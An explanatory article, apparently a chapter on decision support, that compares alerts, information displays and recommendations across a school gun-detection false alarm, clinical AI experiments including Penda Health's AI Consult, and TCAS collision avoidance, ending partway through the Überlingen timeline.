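The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. The report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand and what he was holding, rather than to the crisp packet itself, although Omnilert had blamed the lighting on the packet. Allen is Black, and his grandfather told The Banner that he still believed race had played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because software that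 never receives a person's race can still make more errors for one group, for instance if it finds dark objects harder to distinguish against dark skin or in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would test for this, but it would not show how the people who received the alert interpreted it.

The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year. The training would address a gap, because investigators could not confirm who had attended the original training. But people would still have to remember the procedure while they think a student has a gun.

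*Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes adding a check at police dispatch, closer to where the harm occurs. Cancellations would go automatically into the dispatch system, dispatchers would have to verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would be told that the call came from an AI alert. The organisation helps represent the students in the case, but its proposal is good whatever the court decides about blame. It would have worked at 7:21, after every earlier safeguard had failed, and it does not depend on which of the 15 recipients had read their messages.

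The Lawyers' Committee also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This carries more risk, because reviewers can wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal in the building may know something that the image doesn't show. A dispatcher could instead tell officers that the safety department cancelled the alert but the principal is still worried, so that nobody has to wait for the reviewers to agree. Police would still sometimes respond to a possible gun and find no threat, as they did at Parkville High, another school in the county, on 7 November 2025, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But officers who know the image is doubtful have less reason to arrive with their guns drawn.

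## Emergencies: information with or without a recommendation

When a badly injured child arrives at a hospital, the doctors do not need an alert to know that something is wrong, and they have minutes to choose a treatment. Software could help by organising the facts, or it could also recommend what to do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of help for deciding whether a child needs a blood transfusion and whether the child needs neurosurgery.

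### Twelve injured children and a countdown clock

Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems took part online, more than half of them from surgery. Each judged 12 cases based on real patients. Mastrianni and colleagues chose children for whom one of the two treatments was a borderline decision. The clinicians heard a recording of about a minute and a half that gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, and they had until 30 seconds after it ended to answer. Two physicians independently reviewed each child's records to decide the right answers on transfusion. For neurosurgery, the right answer was whatever had been done for the child, which is a weaker standard because surgeons can make mistakes.

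In three cases, the clinicians had no support. In another three, a display synthesized the information, adding findings as they came up in the recording and highlighting abnormal or worsening values. In the other six, the display also gave an estimate of risk and a recommendation on each treatment when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI system so that they could control its errors, and each clinician received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

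With a synthesis and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.80 times the odds with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the synthesis alone, the ratio was 1.26, which was not a significant gain. The odds with the recommendation were 1.44 times the odds with the synthesis alone, but this difference was not significant either (interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment did not establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

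The study had 35 participants, but the analysis of accuracy left out one who had trouble with the videos. The other 34 made 24 decisions each. A sample of this size, with that many decisions per person, can detect a fairly large gain but is much less useful for showing that something has no effect. The interval for the synthesis alone ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the synthesis could have made decisions slightly worse or nearly doubled the odds of getting them right. All 816 decisions concerned the same 12 children, and most involved individual clinicians judging hard cases that a hospital team would normally discuss.

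### Most clinicians had answered before the advice arrived

Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with correct recommendations and decisions with wrong ones (p = 0.47). This result may understate the harm wrong recommendations can do, because for about a third of the decisions, clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

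A wrong recommendation appeared in time for 71 decisions, and 36 of the final answers (51%) were right, compared with 132 of 203 (65%) after a correct recommendation. Question difficulty probably explains part of that gap, since all the wrong recommendations concerned borderline questions. In 58 of the 71 cases, the clinician had already chosen an answer, and only two of those answers changed from right to wrong. Another 12 answers came only after the wrong recommendation appeared, and half of them were right. Twelve answers are far too few to show how a wrong recommendation affects someone who has not yet formed a view.

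The timing also raises a question about why accuracy improved. These are the proportions of final answers that were right:

| Support | Answered during the recording | Answered after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% |
| Synthesis and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The recommendation appeared only when the recording ended, so it could not have informed the answers in the middle column. Yet the gap between the two AI displays is larger in that column than in the last. Clinicians who corrected an answer after seeing the recommendation would move from the middle column to the last, which explains some of the gap. But clinicians corrected only 16 answers this way, too few to account for all of it. The rest may be chance, or clinicians may have listened more carefully when they expected to check their answers against a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues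 suggest that recommendations helped by making people question their first answers, and some participants described this, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement.

Neither display significantly changed how long clinicians took. The clinicians ranked both as more effective than no support, and they preferred the version with recommendations to no AI. Still, 18 said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried about legal consequences if they rejected the system's advice, and one surgical resident thought junior doctors might be afraid to contradict it.

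Few clinicians had similar worries about the synthesis, which they tended to regard as objective. The false ship report gives reason to doubt that view. The experiment included deliberate errors only in the recommendations, so it did not test whether clinicians would have noticed a wrong blood pressure in the synthesis.

### The same bias as an instruction and as a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that kept the error the same but varied how the system expressed it. The participants were 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the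 man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants had no AI. The others saw output from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained to be either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some of them received prescriptive instructions, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag when the model would have suggested medical help.

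The table gives the odds of calling the police for each group of men, relative to the comparison group. A ratio above 1 means more police calls.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American against white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men against men with no religion mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American against white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
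| Non-experts: Muslim men against men with no religion mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for the biased instruction were statistically significant. Clinical experience gave little protection against it.

The flag probably did less damage because participants still had to decide whether the man in the summary sounded violent, and they had the summary in front of them. An instruction to call the police already implied that he did. The step from flag to instruction is small, since the participants' own rules linked a risk of violence to calling the police, so the size of the difference is surprising. Wording may not fully explain it, however, because the prescriptive system gave advice on every call, while the descriptive one displayed nothing on many of them.

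Adam and colleagues also measured how closely participants followed the output. An instruction from the biased model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.82 (interval 1.81 to 4.40), while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect (0.87, interval 0.57 to 1.33). These intervals do not overlap, but those for clinicians' treatment of African-American men overlap considerably, at 1.06 to 2.25 with the instruction and 0.76 to 1.65 with the flag. The evidence that flags remove a racial disparity is therefore weaker than the evidence that people follow flags less closely than instructions.

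Flags also make good advice less influential. With the unbiased model, an instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. The unbiased model's flags had no significant effect on non-experts. If a hospital wanted staff to act on a reliable model, flags would be less effective than instructions.

### A later test with sepsis doctors

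No one seems to have published a direct replication of the crisis-line experiment, and the most similar later test suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical-care physicians to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in complex cases of sepsis. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

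Physicians without AI chose a top-rated treatment 47% of the time. The figure was 56% with a single recommendation, 48% with options to consider and 43% with options to avoid. Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from having no AI.

The 56% is remarkable because a physician who always followed the poor advice would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 32% of the time. Physicians did follow the advice to some extent, and they were about as drawn to the exact treatment it named when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they also often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. These choices were much more likely to be top-rated than choices further from the advice.

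Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. It requires an option close to the recommended one, and the physicians in their study had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from. Someone choosing between the police and medical help can only accept or reject the advice. The sepsis experiment also did not test a flag or a bias against a group of patients, so it limits how widely the crisis-line result applies but does not overturn it.

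### Why the trauma and crisis-line results differ

The trauma experiment measured whether decisions improved overall across a mix of correct and wrong recommendations, while the crisis-line experiment measured the effect of one kind of error. Both results can hold for the same system, because recommendations can help on average and still do more damage than information when they are wrong. Similarly, the command display in the icing experiment helped pilots only when it was accurate.

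The trauma clinicians also usually had a view before the recommendation arrived, whereas the crisis-line participants saw the AI's output alongside the call summary. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts that suggest why this timing matters. When Rastogi and colleagues showed people a prediction at the start of a task, those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed recommendations after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more willing to accept them. In both experiments, people with less time tended to keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

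Delaying a recommendation makes people less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. In the trauma experiment, 69 final answers were wrong even though the system had shown a correct recommendation. In an emergency, a doctor may also have begun treatment before the advice arrives. Showing it earlier would give it more influence, but the system would have less information to base it on.

How often the advice was wrong matters too. Unaided trauma clinicians were right about 56% of the time and the recommendations were right 75% of the time, so even a clinician who followed every recommendation would probably have improved. The crisis-line calls had no official right answers, so nobody can calculate the same figures for them. But participants started with no measurable bias, which meant that on this measure a biased model could only make them worse. (Adam and colleagues acknowledge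 that stating a man's race or religion so openly may have hidden prejudice that a name or a voice would have brought out.)

The errors also had a different pattern. Suppose a model wrongly recommends police on 50 of 1,000 calls, and 200 of the calls concern Black men. If the errors are random, about ten will be on calls concerning Black men. If the model is biased, all 50 might be, so it would be wrong on a quarter of those calls while its overall error rate was still 5%. Someone who handles eight calls has little chance of noticing the bias. In the trauma experiment, the wrong recommendations concerned borderline treatment decisions, and the researchers did not deliberately target a particular group of patients.

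### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision-support systems should often give no recommendation. A recommendation fixes attention on one option, and the usual explanation then justifies that option, which people may not examine carefully anyway. His alternative, evaluative AI, lets users choose an option and see the evidence for and against it.

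In Miller's example, a doctor diagnoses a mark on a patient's skin. The software narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The mark's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then ask about the other two conditions. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that his approach will probably take more mental effort.

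Tests have had mixed results. For *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 members of the public to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of them. One group saw its prediction with the supporting evidence, and another saw evidence about all three prices without a prediction. The group without a prediction agreed with the model's wrong predictions 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group. It also disagreed with correct predictions slightly more often, 24% of the time compared with 18%. Both groups took about the same amount of time.

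Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the proportion of wrong predictions, replacing the recommendation with evidence reduces agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6w percentage points and increases departures from correct ones by 6.6(1 − w). These changes are equal when w is about 0.24, so people would make fewer mistakes with evidence alone only if the model were wrong more often than that, assuming they treated a more accurate model the same way. The true threshold is probably higher, because someone who rejects one wrong price may choose another.

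In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no significant benefit from evaluative AI. His 375 participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the person earned more and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The average score was 0.20 without AI, 0.17 with only a recommendation and 0.23 with evaluative AI, but differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. Participants took about 52 seconds per case with evaluative AI and 41 with only a recommendation.

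His model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the experiment's pool, so its 25% error rate was close to the 24% threshold, which might help explain why evidence alone did not do better. Participants also had to click to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 in the evaluative group did so in every round. Evidence can also mislead people who see it. Le and colleagues describe a house for which the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price. All the participants chose medium, but the price was high.

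Both experiments used members of the public, and neither involved an emergency. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions in which people have time to explore their options, so it is not meant for much of trauma care. A doctor with 30 seconds left is unlikely to open the evidence on two treatments one after the other. In an emergency, the evidence would probably have to appear without a click, as it did on the trauma display and in the continuous support for pilots choosing where to divert.

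## Language models that advise doctors

The display for trauma teams kept its summary of the facts apart from its recommendation, so Mastrianni and colleagues could test the two separately. A language model usually gives both in one paragraph. Suppose a doctor pastes the record of the patient whose potassium was 6.8 into a chatbot and asks what to do. The reply might read: "Potassium has risen to 6.8 after a missed dialysis session. This is severe hyperkalaemia, with a risk of cardiac arrest. Give insulin and glucose now." The first sentence is advisory information, the second is a situation picture and the third is a recommended action. All three have the same confident tone, and the wording doesn't show which parts the model copied from the record and which it inferred.

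The reply could be wrong in several ways, and each requires a different check.

| Error | In the potassium case | What the doctor would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The patient never missed a dialysis session | The dialysis record, for that one claim |
| Omitted finding | The laboratory noted that red cells had burst in the sample, and the reply leaves this out | The whole record, since nothing in the reply points to the gap |
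| Sound facts, wrong conclusion | The reply mentions the burst cells and still recommends insulin | Whether the facts justify the treatment, which takes medical judgement |

An omission may be the hardest error to find, because every sentence in the reply can be true. To rule one out, the doctor has to do the reading that the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

Harmful recommendations may be a greater danger than invented facts, though invented facts attract the most attention. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by physicians of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where a language model had commented on patients' notes. The physicians found invented content in 50 records (3.4%), mostly abbreviations or drug names that the model had expanded wrongly, and actively harmful recommendations in 115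 (7.8%). The model's guidance as a whole agreed with local treatment guidelines in all but 14 records, and so in at least 101 of the 115 with harmful recommendations. A doctor who checked the guidance only against those guidelines would probably have missed most of the harmful recommendations.

Advice can follow a general rule and still be wrong for one patient. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious diseases, gives the example of a model advising doctors to start HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has cryptococcal disease, a fungal infection. Prompt treatment is normally right for HIV, but it can be fatal when the fungus has infected the brain.

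Of the 115 harmful recommendations in Kenya, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes, but clinicians also completely removed a risk from their own first notes in 118 encounters. The model's fluent style may have contributed to the 67 harmful cases, as it may have with the chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely.

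### Wrong advice for doctors trained to use AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested how much wrong advice harms the diagnostic reasoning of doctors trained to be careful with it. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

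Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to a group that could see recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases. The other 22 could see the original recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for practising doctors.

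Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. The main score covered the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. A second score covered only the doctor's first-choice diagnosis. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and a wrong one earned 0.

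| Score | Original advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the average loss on each case with flawed advice was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Doctors who read the flawed advice presumably lost more, since the average includes doctors who ignored ChatGPT and so could not have been misled.

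If the assistant were wrong in only one case in 20, and each flawed case caused the same loss, the average reasoning score would fall by 1.4 points. Under the automation conundrum, however, each error might do more damage because the assistant was more reliable.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14 points combine the benefit doctors lost by not getting good advice with any damage done by the bad advice. Only the damage would leave them worse off than working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, provides some evidence of such damage. It describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

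All the participants had taken the course, so the result can't show whether it helped them. It does show that wrong advice could still mislead them after 20 hours of training. The main comparison also pools junior and senior doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives better evidence on experience. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions were single categories with no explanation,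 and a written explanation might make an error either easier to spot or more convincing.

The Qazi group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). This time, all 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

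This result is encouraging because the traffic light gave doctors a reason to look again at a particular case. But the researchers had planted the errors, and planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that language models make on their own. If all three models are prone to the same mistake, they could all rate the wrong answer highly. The trial also introduced both cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

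### Penda Health's AI Consult

The Kenyan clinics in the record review belong to Penda Health, a network in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. Penda's software, AI Consult, originally gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and reviews what the officer has already written.

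Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes local guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green** appears as a tick and means no concerns.
- **Yellow** appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
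- **Red** opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the decision unchanged.

A red response is therefore an alert that includes a recommended action. Penda adjusted the instructions and examples to keep red responses rare enough to avoid alert fatigue. In early tests, for example, the model had given red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but too common for the clinics to fix.

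WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an AI warning that led a clinician to reconsider her diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow warning about his raised heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a whoosh that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect.

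*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given 57 of the 106 clinicians access. For the other 49, the software ran invisibly, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have shown. The researchers report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

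A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so by the panel's standards nearly half of the treatment plans still had a meaningful error with the software running.

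Those standards were not very consistent. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The panel also judged care from the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may come from better recording of the same care.

### When clinicians heeded red, and what green meant

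Penda measured how clinicians responded to warnings by tracking visits "left in red", in which the last response on at least one section was still red. At first, this happened in 35–40% of visits in both groups, so displaying the warnings had little effect. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who could not. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from a statistically uncertain 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

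The colours were informative, but green was a weak guarantee. These are the shares of visits in which the panel found an error, grouped by the final colour for that part of the visit, whether or not the clinician could see it:

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

If the panel was right, a clinician who took the green tick to mean "correct" would have been wrong about a fifth of the time on diagnosis and a third of the time on treatment. Penda added the tick because, without it, clinicians waited to see whether a warning was coming.

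Penda's safety reports include omissions by AI Consult. In one case, it did not suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and in another it did not catch a missed positive test for a stomach infection. Korom and colleagues found no report in which its advice had actively caused harm, but there were only 12 reports, and they depended on staff noticing a problem. Two patients died, one in each group, after the model produced red warnings about them. One clinician had no access to the warnings, and the other may not have seen them because the pop-ups were unreliable early in the study.

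Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Their answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care, because patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than patients who received appropriate ones.

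OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, chose the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Concealing the groups from the panel protects against some bias, but it was still important for a more independent team to look at patients' outcomes.

### A trial with 9,691 patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial at 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded it. Penda staff were again among the authors, but no author listed an affiliation with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

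Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which WEMU reported as a 23% decrease. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. Zimmerman, for instance, had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without. If patients there were more likely to get worse whatever the treatment, the raw rates would make AI Consult seem less effective than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, so the trial did not show that patients benefited. One of the researchers told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, since treatment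 rarely fails in primary care.

Reviewers of notes from 2,000 encounters were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. However, the researchers found no clear difference in several practices, including correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice in 4.2% of them as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of these responses justified. Since the panel had rated nearly 92% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate, officers probably passed up more good advice than bad.

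### Advice before a decision and review after it

In the Qazi trial, doctors could read the model's diagnosis before forming their own. At Penda, the officer usually decides first, so if the model then misses a mistake, the patient gets the same care they would have had without the software. A wrong diagnosis shown at the start can do more harm, because the doctor may accept it when they would otherwise have reached the right one.

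Review after a decision can still do harm in two ways. Suppose officers make 30 mistakes in 100 visits, and the model's warnings lead them to correct eight of these but also to spoil two of the 70 decisions that were right. They end with 24 mistakes instead of 30. Now suppose that officers grow careless because they expect the software to catch their errors. If they correct and spoil decisions at the same rates, the whole benefit disappears once they start with about 38 mistakes. (All these numbers are invented.)

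The Penda data show no sign of such carelessness. Among officers who could see the warnings, the share of visits in which the model's first response on at least one section was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the officers were learning from the warnings. But the measure relies on the same model's judgments, so it would not reveal growing carelessness about the kinds of error that the model misses.

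Penda's system also comments on the patient's history before the officer has entered a diagnosis, so it may influence the diagnosis as well as review it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a design closer to giving advice first, in which the AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and found some sign of overreliance.

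The 14-point loss in the Qazi trial and the 16% fall in diagnostic errors at Penda do not show that one design does about as much harm as the other does good, because they measure different things. The first is a difference in percentage points on a scoring scale between doctors given partly wrong advice and doctors given sound advice. The second is a relative reduction in the number of visits with an error, measured against a group that had no AI. The Qazi doctors worked on written cases, with an average of 12 and a half minutes for each and no patient to examine, while the Kenyan officers had different training and treated real patients. Both studies used GPT-4o, but Qazi and colleagues chose how often it would be wrong, while Penda gave it local guidelines and added no deliberate errors. A fair comparison would give similar doctors the same cases and the same advice, and vary only when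 the advice appeared.

Review also has to come while the officer can still change the plan. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, as Korom and colleagues explain, the officer had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to retract. Penda therefore ran the check each time the officer finished a section of the record instead, and cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds.

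## Collision avoidance: traffic alerts and climb or descend instructions

Large airliners generally have to carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) as a last protection when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. When TCAS issues an instruction to climb, the crew has about five seconds to start climbing, and they are trained to do so before looking for the reason. Penda's clinical officers, by contrast, could read a red warning, think about it and leave their decision unchanged.

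TCAS II, the airliner version, normally gives two outputs in sequence. The first, a traffic advisory, is an alert. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", a symbol on a display changes shape and colour, and the crew should look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, the system issues a resolution advisory, which recommends an action such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", but never a turn.

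TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote by hand, not machine learning. A learned system could give a crew the same two outputs with the same number of seconds to respond, so the lessons about alerts and instructions apply to learned systems too. But evidence about how often TCAS is right doesn't show how often a learned system would be.

### How TCAS times its warnings

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically, usually with their altitude. From successive replies it calculates how soon each aircraft could arrive:

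τ = distance between the aircraft / closing speed.

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a τ of 40 seconds. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude, and generally issues an output only when both times are short enough. The FAA gives these thresholds in its booklet on version 7.1 of TCAS II:

| Altitude of the aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
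| Below about 1,000 ft above the ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Earlier warnings would protect against more collisions, but they would also be triggered by more aircraft that were going to pass safely. These false alarms are a particular problem near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together.

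Time alone is a poor guide when two aircraft are closing slowly. If they are half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots, τ is still 90 seconds, though a small turn could bring them together almost at once. TCAS therefore also has minimum distances that can trigger an alert or instruction whatever the value of τ.

The software chooses an instruction by projecting both flight paths and comparing a climb with a descent. It aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude, and prefers a direction that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the mildest instruction that should achieve the gap.

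When both aircraft have TCAS II, the first system to select a climb or descent sends a message restricting the other to the opposite direction. Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address, an identifying number, then reverses its selection. The crews don't have to speak to each other or even know which aircraft is involved.

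### Why crews act before they check

TCAS assumes that the pilot will respond to an initial instruction within five seconds, accelerating upward or downward at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If the instruction later strengthens or reverses, TCAS assumes a response within two and a half seconds.

These assumptions make it possible to estimate what a delay costs. If an aircraft starts in level flight, T is the warning in seconds and d is the pilot's delay, the change in height by the time the aircraft meet is about

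25 × (T − d) − 39 feet.

With 35 seconds' warning and a five-second delay, the aircraft moves about 710 feet vertically, more than TCAS's 600-foot target at most cruising altitudes. If the crew spends another ten seconds checking the instruction, the aircraft moves about 460 feet. Both distances are reduced by 39 feet to allow for the time the aircraft takes to reach its full rate of climb or descent. At the lowest altitudes where instructions are available, the warning is only 15 seconds, so the same delay and check would leave no time for the aircraft to climb or descend.

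The crew can do little to check a climb or descend instruction. At a closing speed of 900 knots, an aircraft 35 seconds away is nearly nine nautical miles off. The traffic display shows roughly where it is, but TCAS cannot measure its bearing precisely enough to show which way it is heading.

The FAA expects a crew to follow a TCAS climb or descend instruction, even against an order from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the flight or the crew has definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. Most controllers cannot see that TCAS has issued an instruction until a pilot reports it, so a controller who gives a contrary order may not know about the instruction. A crew must not depart from its clearance on the basis of a traffic advisory alone. The advisory gives no direction coordinated with the other aircraft, so any manoeuvre would be partly a guess.

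Safety studies support following TCAS instructions, estimating that the system reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. Those that remain include some that TCAS itself causes, for instance because another aircraft reports the wrong altitude or manoeuvres unexpectedly. A crew that always follows the instructions will therefore, very rarely, be put in danger by doing so. The case for always following them depends on crews being unable to recognise those rare cases in five seconds.

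According to the FAA, pilots ignored most initial TCAS instructions to reverse direction, such as an instruction to climb during a descent. Designers responded by making TCAS, in some encounters, first give a milder instruction that fitted what the pilots probably intended. They also replaced the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend less steeply, because some pilots had done the opposite. The new phrase, "Level off, level off", is clearer to crews who have to obey without stopping to interpret it.

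### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, at night. They collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Time (UTC) | Seconds to impact | What happened |
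|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
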